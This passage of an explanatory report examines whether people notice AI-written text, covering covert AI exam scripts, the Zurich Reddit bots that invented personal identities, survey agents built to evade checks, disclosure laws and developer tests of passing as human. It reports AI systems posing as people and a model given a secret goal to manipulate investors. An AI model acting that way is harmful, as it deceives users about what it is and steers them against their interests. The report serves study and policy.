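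The results also don't rule out that a minority of readers suspected AI. The first experiment had about 160 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one. Suppose that knowing about AI lowers ratings by one standard deviation, and that uninformed readers put the chance of AI at 20% on average. Their ratings would then fall by only 0.2 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would miss more often than not. Two experiments are less likely to both miss such an effect, but a few readers in every hundred could have had doubts without noticeably changing the averages.

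### Exam answers from 33 invented students

University markers have more reason than most readers to think about AI. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 to online psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023, using accounts for 33 invented students. The prompt had no persona and asked only for an answer of a certain length with references to academic literature. The researchers deleted reference lists and formatted the essays but otherwise left the answers unchanged.

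Markers graded 63 AI scripts alongside 1,134 from real students, so AI scripts made up about 5% of the total. They reported four of the AI scripts for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those reports. The detection rate was therefore at most 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 15%. All four were among the 46 sets of short answers. Markers reported none of the 17 essays, even though these were supposed to be 1,500 words long and so offered far more evidence. With so few reports, that difference could be chance. On average, the AI scripts earned grades just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts.

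In meetings after the study, almost all of these markers said they had known that AI threatened exams. The school had told them to look for work that seemed "too good to be true", covered material from outside the course or cited sources that didn't support its claims. Some had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with scripts they suspected.

A better explanation may be that markers need more than a hunch to accuse a student. The lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's study identified 57% of AI passages but also flagged 36% of the human ones. Markers could not keep reporting a third of the class for misconduct, so sensible ones set a high threshold for reporting. They therefore miss most AI text even if they can tell it from human text to some extent.

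The size of that ability is unknown because Scarfe and colleagues' results don't include how often markers reported real students. If that rate was also 6%, d′ was zero. If it was 1%, d′ was about 0.8, close to the value for "Human or Not". The rate for real students would still be an imperfect baseline, since they took the exams at home and some may have used AI.

The university's records also leave out any doubts that markers kept to themselves. A repeat of the study could ask markers afterwards to estimate confidentially the probability that AI wrote each script. It would also need some scripts written under supervision. Markers today may be much quicker to suspect AI than they were in 2023. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among instructors can slide into "full-on paranoia", which would increase both false and correct accusations.

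### Invented lives on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known field experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written arguments without telling anyone.

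Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned versions of the system. The first gave the models only the post. The second added a separate model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and waited at least ten minutes before posting it.

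The accounts often claimed a personal connection to the topic. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum moderators' announcement of the experiment, lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account claiming to work at a domestic violence shelter.

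In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% contained a first-person claim to some identity or experience. Unlike the introverted 19-year-old in the live tests, who seemed human partly because of knowing so little, the characters in these comments claimed to know more than the reader. Their claims rested on experience that a stranger could hardly check and might feel cruel for questioning.

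According to the draft, users of r/ChangeMyView never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The students in *LLMs Among Us*, who knew there were bots on their network, marked 23% of them as bots. But r/ChangeMyView users may have had suspicions they didn't voice. Some may have simply moved on to the next comment, and the forum may have discouraged others from speaking up. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure users that Rule 3 didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests that users had reason to think an accusation might normally break the rules.

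Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their posts from other users, according to a copy of 404 Media's report on Administrata. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than their prose. Because of the shadowbans, users had fewer chances to notice the bots than the number of comments suggests.

The AI comments that people saw were persuasive. Those from the first two versions earned deltas 17% and 18% of the time, and those from the fine-tuned model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted. A delta also shows only that a comment persuaded the poster, who may still have suspected that a machine wrote it.

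Users did not suspect AI, though Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis suggests that the AI comments differed from human ones in ways they might have noticed. About 75% of the AI comments appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience, whereas earlier research on the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. However, the human figures come from separate studies, not from the same threads. Another reported contrast, that the AI comments expressed disagreement 93% of the time, is weaker than it looks because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge it.

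### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that people hadn't come to the forum "to be experimented upon". They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

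The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Outside researchers judged the experiment more harshly. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose without that trust.

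Reddit's chief lawyer then announced that the company was considering legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised, abandoned publication and permanently stopped using their data (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

The only source for the statement that nobody raised concerns is therefore one sentence in an abandoned draft. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed obtained them that way. A researcher could partly check the claim by searching the surviving threads for replies that accuse the accounts of being bots. But nobody can find out what users thought and didn't write, or be sure that every user who replied was a person.

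### Survey respondents who don't exist

Survey researchers with thousands of responses can't examine each one to judge who wrote it, so most rely on automatic checks for careless or inconsistent answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete surveys as a person with assigned demographics. The agent evaded such checks, and Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human.

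He showed that AI agents could do this, but not how often they do. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Andrew Gordon and colleagues tried to find out using a detection tool from Prolific, the company that supplied participants for many of the experiments above. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

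In an earlier test, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But with 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, so false alarms alone could account for the 1%. The test covered five AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch an agent designed to evade detection, as Westwood's was. A low count could mean either that such agents are rare or that they are common and go undetected.

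The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots that Gordon's team tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests the flagged responses didn't come from a good model. Gordon thinks they came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

Prolific funded the study and employs Gordon. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because the company hasn't released the tool to them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, replied to Westwood. They accept that AI may cause problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks.

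### Suspicion that arises unprompted

Some people do raise the question themselves. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia had a language model check 863 one- to three-star Amazon book reviews for suspicions of AI authorship. It flagged 38 of them (4.4%), although two of these said nothing about it. Of the other 36, seven offered no evidence. The rest most often cited the style of the prose and a lack of depth.

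Dibia measured suspicion only in critical reviews, mainly those that other customers had voted most helpful, so the figures don't show what share of all readers suspected AI. Readers who suspected AI but enjoyed the book or never wrote a review aren't counted. The book most often accused of AI use, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had an average rating of 4.1 stars, although nine of its 18 critical reviews expressed suspicion of AI.

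The reviews also can't show whether the suspicion was right, since nobody outside the publishers knows how most of the books were written. Books from before ChatGPT are a partial exception. One reviewer accused a book published in 2018 and another a book from 2019, so both were almost certainly wrong. Dibia's figures make it possible to work out how often reviewers suspected older and newer books:

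| Books | Critical reviews | Reviews flagged for suspecting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2023 | 223 | 3 (1.3%) |
| Published in 2023 or later | 640 | 35 (5.5%) |
| Published in 2023 or later, without the Generative AI category | 603 | 22 (3.6%) |

Reviewers suspected newer books of being AI-written about four times as often as older ones, but this may not mean they were noticing real signs of AI writing. Much of the difference comes from books about generative AI, all of which are recent, and without them the remaining gap could be due to chance. Some reviews of the older books may also date from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have thought to accuse an author of using AI.

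Dibia distinguishes these vague complaints, in which "AI-generated" can be little more than an insult, from cases where several reviewers cite specific evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide said that its author didn't exist and that its photos showed the wrong plants. A laboratory test of prose would leave out such clues, so experiments may understate what people can detect in everyday life when something makes them look.

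People also look for AI when dating online. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit threads in which users wonder whether a match is a bot, and one by a user whose match took them for an AI and stopped replying. On Character.AI, where people knowingly chat with AI characters, some users ask whether a human is secretly writing the replies. The researchers found these threads by searching for phrases such as "am I talking to a bot", so the threads show that people ask the question but not how often.

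Failing to suspect anything can do the most harm in cases of fraud. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) covers fraudulent text messages tailored to their recipients. Participants who were asked which messages AI had written did no better than chance. They expected AI messages to be too formal, too perfect or full of exclamation marks, and saw abbreviations such as "RN" for "right now" as human.

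That result shows how well people can tell AI messages from human ones after researchers have raised the possibility of AI. Outside a study, the recipient mainly needs to know whether the message is honest. Someone who recognises a scam can delete it without deciding whether a criminal or a model wrote it, and someone who believes the message has little reason to wonder who wrote it. Researchers comparing AI with human scammers would need to count how many people reply or pay, and record suspicions of fraud separately from suspicions of AI.

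## What the evidence means for disclosure rules

People who have no reason to suspect AI rarely look for it. Disclosure laws require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but some apply only where people wouldn't otherwise realise it. To know whether such a law requires a notice, a company has to predict what its users will believe, and detection studies can help with that. Other laws apply whatever users believe, so the studies matter mainly to the debate over whether those laws are worth having.

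### What triggers a duty

The main rules in force in December 2026 have quite different triggers:

| Trigger | Law | What it covers | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is not obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | August 2026 |
| The chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human | California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | January 2026 |
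| The operator knows that the user is a minor | California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | January 2026 (a new law repeals this duty) |
| Any use at all | New York's S-3008C | AI companions | November 2025 |
| Somebody uses a bot to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | California's 2018 bot law | Automated online accounts | July 2019 |
| AI wrote a published text on a matter of public interest, and nobody reviewed it and took responsibility | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published text | August 2026 |

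Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the exception for obvious AI very narrow. A provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then how observant an average member of that audience is. The exception applies only if such a person would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with an AI, and knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough to meet that test.

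A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the general public generally doesn't, because its users may include children, older people and people who know little about AI. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

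One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to satisfy the Act. Riskier products, such as AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice, will probably need reminders too. The system must also identify itself as an AI when a user asks what it is or seems confused about that. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant".

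The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page introducing the longer document, lets chatbot providers choose how to inform users. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, covers only marking and labelling AI-generated content. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI output, but these help software more than readers, who can't see them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and Paul, Weiss give a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable.

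In California, SB 243 requires a notice only if a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, however human they seem. An earlier version of the bill would have required reminders to every user every three hours that the chatbot was artificial. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments limited these reminders to users known to be minors, and the bill lost some of its support after this and other changes.

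In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which takes effect in January 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the act replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with much broader ones, including requirements for risk assessments and independent audits. Most of the new rules begin in July 2027. The reasonable-person rule for users in general remains.

New York has a simpler law, S-3008C, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts among the first on companion chatbots. As enacted in 2025, it requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues. These requirements apply regardless of whether the user is a child or how convincing the bot is.

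California's older bot law applies only when someone uses a bot to try to sell something or influence a vote. It prohibits them from misleading people about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence. The law doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be a lonely teenager and never sells or campaigns, even if everyone believes it is human.

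### Published text, real people and professionals

Article 50(4) applies to published text regardless of whether readers would think a person wrote it. A business or public body that uses AI to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label the text unless a competent person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts. An AI-generated book on climate change published without review needs a label, but an AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't.

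Much of the writing in the detection studies would need no label. The guidelines exclude private correspondence, including professional correspondence, so the thank-you notes and cover letters that Zhu and Molnar used would be exempt. Students who have AI write their homework are also exempt because this counts as personal use. A newspaper can publish AI articles without a label if its editors review them properly.

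The bots that posted on r/ChangeMyView with invented life stories are a harder case. Article 50(1) normally requires AI bots on social networks to identify themselves, but the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A campaign group that ran the same bots in Europe today would not be exempt. Having staff glance at each comment wouldn't remove the duty either, and a proper fact-check would show that the trauma counsellor was made up.

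The Act has a separate rule for deep fakes, but it covers only images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Its test is stricter than the one for chatbots because the company has to consider the different groups likely to see the content, rather than an average viewer. Content that would fool just one of those groups, such as children, may meet the test. A cloned recording of a politician's voice therefore needs a label, while typed answers in the politician's style, like those Herbold and colleagues generated, come under the weaker rule for published text.

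A California law from 2010 does cover typed impersonation. It criminalizes posing online as a real person, knowingly and without consent, to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. The impersonation must be credible, meaning that another person would reasonably believe it, or reasonably did. Whether that person knows the one being imitated could matter a great deal, because the strangers in Guo's experiment found an imitation more convincing than the real volunteer, while the volunteer's friends did not.

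California's AB 489, discussed in the National Law Review, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving care or advice. A violation doesn't require proof that a patient believed the claim. This seems sensible because the clinicians in Franke Föyen's study could not tell an expert's advice from a model's, so patients would have little chance of recognizing a fake doctor by the quality of the answers.

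### "Obvious" and "misled"

The law firm ZwillGen describes the trigger in California's SB 243 as common, with similar rules in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. The EU and California tests differ substantially, though they sound equivalent.

The EU exempts a chatbot from disclosure only if almost no users would take it for a person when it is unlabelled. California requires disclosure only if enough users would make that mistake to conclude that the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. Neither law sets a percentage, and both describe a hypothetical person, so a court would not decide on the share of users fooled alone. But suppose that, in practice, the EU exempts chatbots that fool fewer than 2% of users, and California requires a notice from those that fool more than half. A chatbot that fools 30% would then have to identify itself in the EU but not in California.

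California courts might well set a lower threshold. In trademark disputes, American courts have accepted surveys as evidence of likely confusion even when far fewer than half of shoppers were confused. Even with a threshold of 25%, a wide range of chatbots would be neither obvious nor misleading in the legal sense.

The two laws also differ in who has to prove what. An EU provider must show that its chatbot is obviously an AI. In California, a user who sues would normally have to show that the chatbot was misleading and that the missing notice caused an injury, and could then recover $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A company that is unsure how convincing its chatbot is therefore has more reason to add a notice in Europe than in California.

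### One model in three roles

A companionship app could pair users with either a person or GPT-4.5 without telling them which. Its operator could leave the model in its default style, have it play Jones and Bergen's introverted 19-year-old, or have it imitate a real teenager in chats with that teenager's friends.

In California, a company whose users are students might not have to tell them they are talking to an AI until it added the persona. In the three-party test, students picked GPT-4.5 as the human in just over a quarter of games without the persona and in more than two-thirds with it, so a reasonable student would probably recognise the default style. In the EU, the company would have to disclose the AI in both cases, because its nature is far from obvious if a quarter of students choose it even when they know that one of their two partners is a machine.

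These win rates are only a rough guide to m. Users of the app would have no human partner to compare the model with, and many would never wonder whether they were talking to AI. Both differences would probably make the model more convincing. But even the version without a persona had instructions to pass as human. A normal assistant has no such instructions and might be recognizable as AI from its first message.

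There is hardly any evidence on older adults. The Prolific workers in the same test were 39 on average and judged the default GPT-4.5 to be the human in 42% of games, which leaves the Californian answer uncertain even for them. Their results don't show how people in their seventies would do. Under the guidelines, if older people are likely to use a system, the provider should expect less of the average user, whether or not older people are in fact worse at recognising AI.

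Whether an imitation would mislead friends of the person imitated depends on how the company built it. In *IMPersona*, friends and relatives called a prompted GPT-4o human in 5% of chats and the best fine-tuned model human in 44%. The prompted version probably wouldn't mislead a reasonable friend, but the fine-tuned one might. Of these cases, the prompted version also comes closest to being obviously AI in the EU sense. But those judges, unlike a friend who gets an ordinary message, knew they might be talking to a machine.

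| Rule | Default style | Invented 19-year-old | Imitation of a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, "obvious" exception | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| California, reasonable person | Probably none for students; unclear for older adults | Notice for students; probably for older adults | Depends on the quality of the imitation |
| California, known minors (SB 243) | Notice for minors | Notice for minors | Notice for minors |
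| New York | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| California's bot law | Notice only to avoid liability for a deceptive sale or campaign | Same | Same |

The persona could still matter under the bot law as evidence of intent. A company that leaves a model in its default style can say it never meant to mislead anyone. This is much harder to argue if the company's prompt describes a teenager's hobbies and spelling and tells the model to convince people it is human.

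If a company lets its customers write their own personas, it also can't rely on tests of its product's default style, because they are no evidence of what users will meet. The EU guidelines partly address this by requiring the provider to make sure that its system informs people, whoever deploys it.

### Whom a regulator would have to test

A regulator checking a claim that a system is obviously an AI would need to test the people least likely to recognise it among those who can reasonably be expected to use it. For an app open to everyone, this means children, older adults and people with little experience of AI. It probably also means people using a second language, since the guidelines tell providers to consider linguistic factors. Few detection studies have included children, older adults or second-language readers.

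The test wouldn't have to be large if the AI was obvious. If 59 users try the app and none takes the AI for a person, the true rate of mistakes is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 users with no mistakes. The regulator would need this many users from each group, because results from students don't show how often 80-year-olds would mistake the AI for a person.

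How the regulator asks the question would also matter. Asking "Was your partner human or AI?" raises a suspicion that users may not have had. Users could first describe the partner in their own words, then answer the direct question. Some users should also chat with real people. Otherwise, users who suspect everyone would make any chatbot seem easy to detect.

Californian regulators would instead naturally test how many of a chatbot's ordinary users it misleads, since SB 243 doesn't direct them to the most vulnerable users. SB 1119 may make this easier to test for children, because operators will have to determine each user's age or give everybody the protections meant for minors. Eichen and Leong explain that the age signal apps will receive from phones and computers has four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The signal will help regulators compare children with adults,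 but it won't distinguish younger adults from older ones.

The EU's research exemption leaves room for such experiments. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers studying whether people can distinguish AI systems from humans in spoken conversation need not disclose the AI during the study. Companies have less freedom, because a separate exclusion covers product testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that removed the notice for live customers to prove they could tell its chatbot was an AI could break the law if they couldn't.

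### Do people notice, and what do they do then?

A notice is useful only if people read it, and they often skip text they are shown before using a service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy altogether, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, one of which required giving up a first-born child as payment. This supports the Commission's refusal to accept notices in terms and conditions, but it is weak evidence about whether people would read a single sentence at the top of a chat.

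People do notice when a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. The fall was smaller when the disclosure came later. Companies can't delay disclosure this way under the EU rules, which require people to be informed by the first interaction at the latest. The calls in the experiment were highly structured and took place several years ago. Customers who are used to talking with AI may react less strongly, as those with more experience of AI did in the experiment.

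Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages on public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about its author. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed their views.

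Labeling headlines as AI-generated modestly reduces readers' trust in them, even when the headlines are true or written by a person. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which readers rated labeled headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Readers reacted this way because they assumed that the AI had worked without any human supervision.

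A label on some items may also change how people see the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Labels on AI text might similarly make unlabelled text seem more human, but the experiments concerned truth, not authorship, and the effect could be larger or smaller.

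None of these experiments followed people through weeks of conversation with the same companion, the situation New York's three-hour reminders address. A simple study could randomly assign users to a single notice, a permanent badge or regular reminders, then ask a month later what they believed about their companion and how much they relied on it. Belief and reliance need separate questions, because someone can know a companion is a machine and still depend on it.

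### Should every chatbot identify itself?

The best argument for an unconditional duty to disclose is that nobody can reliably predict whom a chatbot will fool. Its success depends on the persona, the users and how much time they have, and the next model may be more convincing. A rule that depends on users' perceptions therefore encourages companies to guess in their own favour. It is also harder to enforce, because an investigator can check for a notice by opening the app, but may need an experiment to find out whether the app would mislead a reasonable person.

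A duty to answer honestly when users ask is not enough on its own, because people who suspect nothing, like Zhu and Molnar's readers, have no reason to ask. It would still be better than letting models stay in character, as those in *IMPersona* did.

Critics reply that people stop noticing disclosures that appear everywhere. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness" and wants disclosures to suit the context. This argument is stronger against frequent pop-ups than against a single notice. Someone who chats with an AI companion for 20 minutes a day would see New York's notice at most once a day, though after a few months they might well dismiss it unread. A permanent label beside the bot's name wouldn't interrupt anyone, but people could stop noticing that too.

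The loss of trust is a more serious objection for written text. Zhu and Molnar's readers thought less of senders they knew had used AI, and Altay and Gilardi's readers took a label to mean AI had done everything. Suppose a nurse whose first language isn't English writes a report herself and has a model correct the grammar. If the law makes her label it, many readers will credit the model with the whole report. Detection software already tends to misjudge writers like her, and a broad duty to label would also penalize them for being honest.

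The EU mostly avoids this by exempting standard editing from the marking rules and reviewed text from labelling. As a result, a publisher can review an article generated entirely by AI and publish it without telling readers that AI wrote it. A more precise label could distinguish "AI corrected the language" from "AI wrote this". But somebody would have to decide how much correction counts as rewriting, and most people who use a model to write probably do something in between.

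In live chat, there is usually no human author for a notice to discredit. If the system composes and sends the replies, "You are talking to an AI" is accurate. This makes an unconditional duty to disclose much easier to defend for chatbots than for text. Under the EU guidelines, which make a similar distinction, Article 50(1) doesn't apply when a human customer service agent uses AI to help compose replies, reviews them and sends them as the customer's main contact.

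Finally, the people who do the most harm won't comply. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to impersonate a victim's relative and ask for money is already committing fraud, and won't disclose that the messages come from an AI. An unconditional disclosure law might help the fraudster by making unlabelled accounts look safer.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unlabelled accounts are bots, and that fraudsters run 20 of them. After a new law takes effect, the honest operators of the other 80 label theirs. The share of unlabelled accounts that are bots falls from 10% to 2.2%, but the share run by these fraudsters rises from 2% to 2.2%. Users would therefore be right to think that an unlabelled account is more likely to be human, but they would be making a mistake if they became less wary of fraud as a result.

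This is a reason to explain to people what a missing label means and to pursue fraud in other ways as well. It hardly justifies leaving the other 80 bots unlabelled, because labels give their users accurate information whatever the fraudsters do.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Experiments can estimate how many people a chatbot misleads, but they can't determine how many is too many. If 30% of users take an unlabelled chatbot for a person, it misleads 300 of every 1,000 users, while a notice tells the other 700 something they already know. The EU rule treats the 300 mistakes as clearly worse than the 700 needless notices. A Californian court could decide that a reasonable person would have known it was a chatbot. The figures are the same in both places, and the disagreement is about how to weigh the mistakes against the needless notices. That surely depends on the product, since mistaking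 a quiz bot for a person matters less than confiding for a year in a companion bot that you believe is a person.

The fall in sales that Luo and colleagues measured is open to the same kind of dispute. A company could argue that the notice triggered a prejudice and led customers to turn down an offer they would have been happy to accept. A consumer advocate could argue that if customers refuse to buy from a machine once they know it is one, sales made without the notice depended on hiding something they cared about. Researchers could ask customers later whether they regretted buying, but the answers wouldn't settle whether a company may withhold a fact because it expects people to react badly to it.

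Whether a label has worked also depends on what it is for. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone believed the label, but the messages were just as persuasive with it as without it. That is a failure if labels are meant to protect voters from AI persuasion, but close to a complete success if they are meant to tell people when AI is addressing them, because people are entitled to know that whatever they then do with the knowledge.

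## Measuring how well a model can pass as human

Disclosure rules mostly concern a chatbot as its provider has set it up. A company assessing a new model before release has a harder problem, because other people will later give the model personas the company never tried. The company needs to know how convincingly the model could pass as human if someone used it to deceive.

### Whose pass rate is it?

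A pass rate depends on the model, the prompt, the comparison humans and the judges. Among students, a persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 28% to 69%. Llama 3.1 with the same persona won 45% of its games among students and 65% among Prolific workers, so whether it seemed more human than real people depended on who took part. A pass rate of 54% is poor if judges call real people human 67% of the time, but good if they do so 52% of the time.

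One reply is that only the highest rate matters, because a fraudster will use whichever persona works. Chess programs, similarly, aren't rated on their weakest settings. On this view, the 73% that GPT-4.5 reached with the persona measures its capability, and the 36% it reached without one shows only that a bad prompt can make a good model fail.

The reply is right that an average over weak prompts would understate the danger. But the best rate found so far may be well below the best rate possible. After testing 45 AI players in 2023, Jones and Bergen still thought it very likely that much more effective prompts existed. The best imitator can also depend on who judges, so a tester who wanted to report only the best one would first have to choose the judges. In Guo's experiment, the imitator that strangers found most convincing was the one that friends found least convincing.

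Some conclusions about a model hold across different groups of judges. Students and Prolific workers both picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, so it can pass as human in a five-minute chat with a stranger when given a suitable persona. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim, because the experiments didn't test GPT-4.5 on people in their seventies or have it imitate somebody the judge knew.

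### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, training and tools to bring out a model's best performance. With little elicitation, a test mostly measures the model's default behavior. GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA with a plain prompt, but it beat real people when given a persona. A low score with a plain prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't pass, since the testers may have given up too early. One well-confirmed success is enough to show that a model can pass under the conditions tested.

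Tests that use only prompts may badly underestimate how well a determined impersonator could make a model pass as human. When Shi and colleagues imitated people whom the judges knew, GPT-4o with a prompt passed in 5% of chats, while a much smaller Llama model fine-tuned on the person's full message history passed in 44%.

A model may also score badly because its training makes it refuse the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports simulated influence campaigns run with a "helpful-only" version, which had less of the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This version scored close to the maximum, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The refusals are good evidence of how the released model will respond to an open request to suppress votes, but weaker evidence of how it will respond to persona prompts, since a description of a shy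 teenager who likes video games looks harmless.

Testers can show how much effort matters by reporting more than one score. OpenAI shows some of GPT-5.6's results as a curve across levels of effort. A similar curve for passing as human could plot the pass rate against the hours spent writing prompts or the amount of training data. Shi's results already form a rough version of this curve. The fine-tuned imitator's pass rate was still rising when the training data ran out, so there is no reason to treat 44% as a ceiling.

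### Other kinds of deception

A model that passes as human gives people a false belief about what it is. It may be honest about everything else, and a model that discloses that it is an AI can still deceive people in other ways.

A model can influence people for a hidden purpose without pretending to be human or planting false beliefs about the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a secret goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. Participants in the finance test thought they were trying out an AI investment service, so the model had no need to pose as a person. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also told the model not to deceive participants or invent facts, and it still changed more people's minds about investments than a set of written arguments did.

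Whether a model can get money or compliance from people is a separate question, because it depends on what they do. Passing as human mattered a great deal for Luo's sales chatbots, but an AI label made little difference to the effect of the political messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested. Estimating the number of victims from a 73% win rate would require testing the particular fraud.

The word "deception" also covers behaviour unrelated to posing as a person. OpenAI tests GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviours that include using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists strategic deception separately from persuasion and manipulation. A good result on any of these tests is not evidence that a model would fail to pass as human.

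### What developers and governments test

Google DeepMind has published the most extensive of these developer tests on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, then gave their opinion again. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers also measured behaviour, such as whether people would give up part of their bonus to support a cause.

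The researchers varied how strongly they prompted the model to manipulate people. In the policy studies, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when they told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Yet the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or behaviour, so a model's tendency to manipulate evidently needs to be tested separately from its effect on people.

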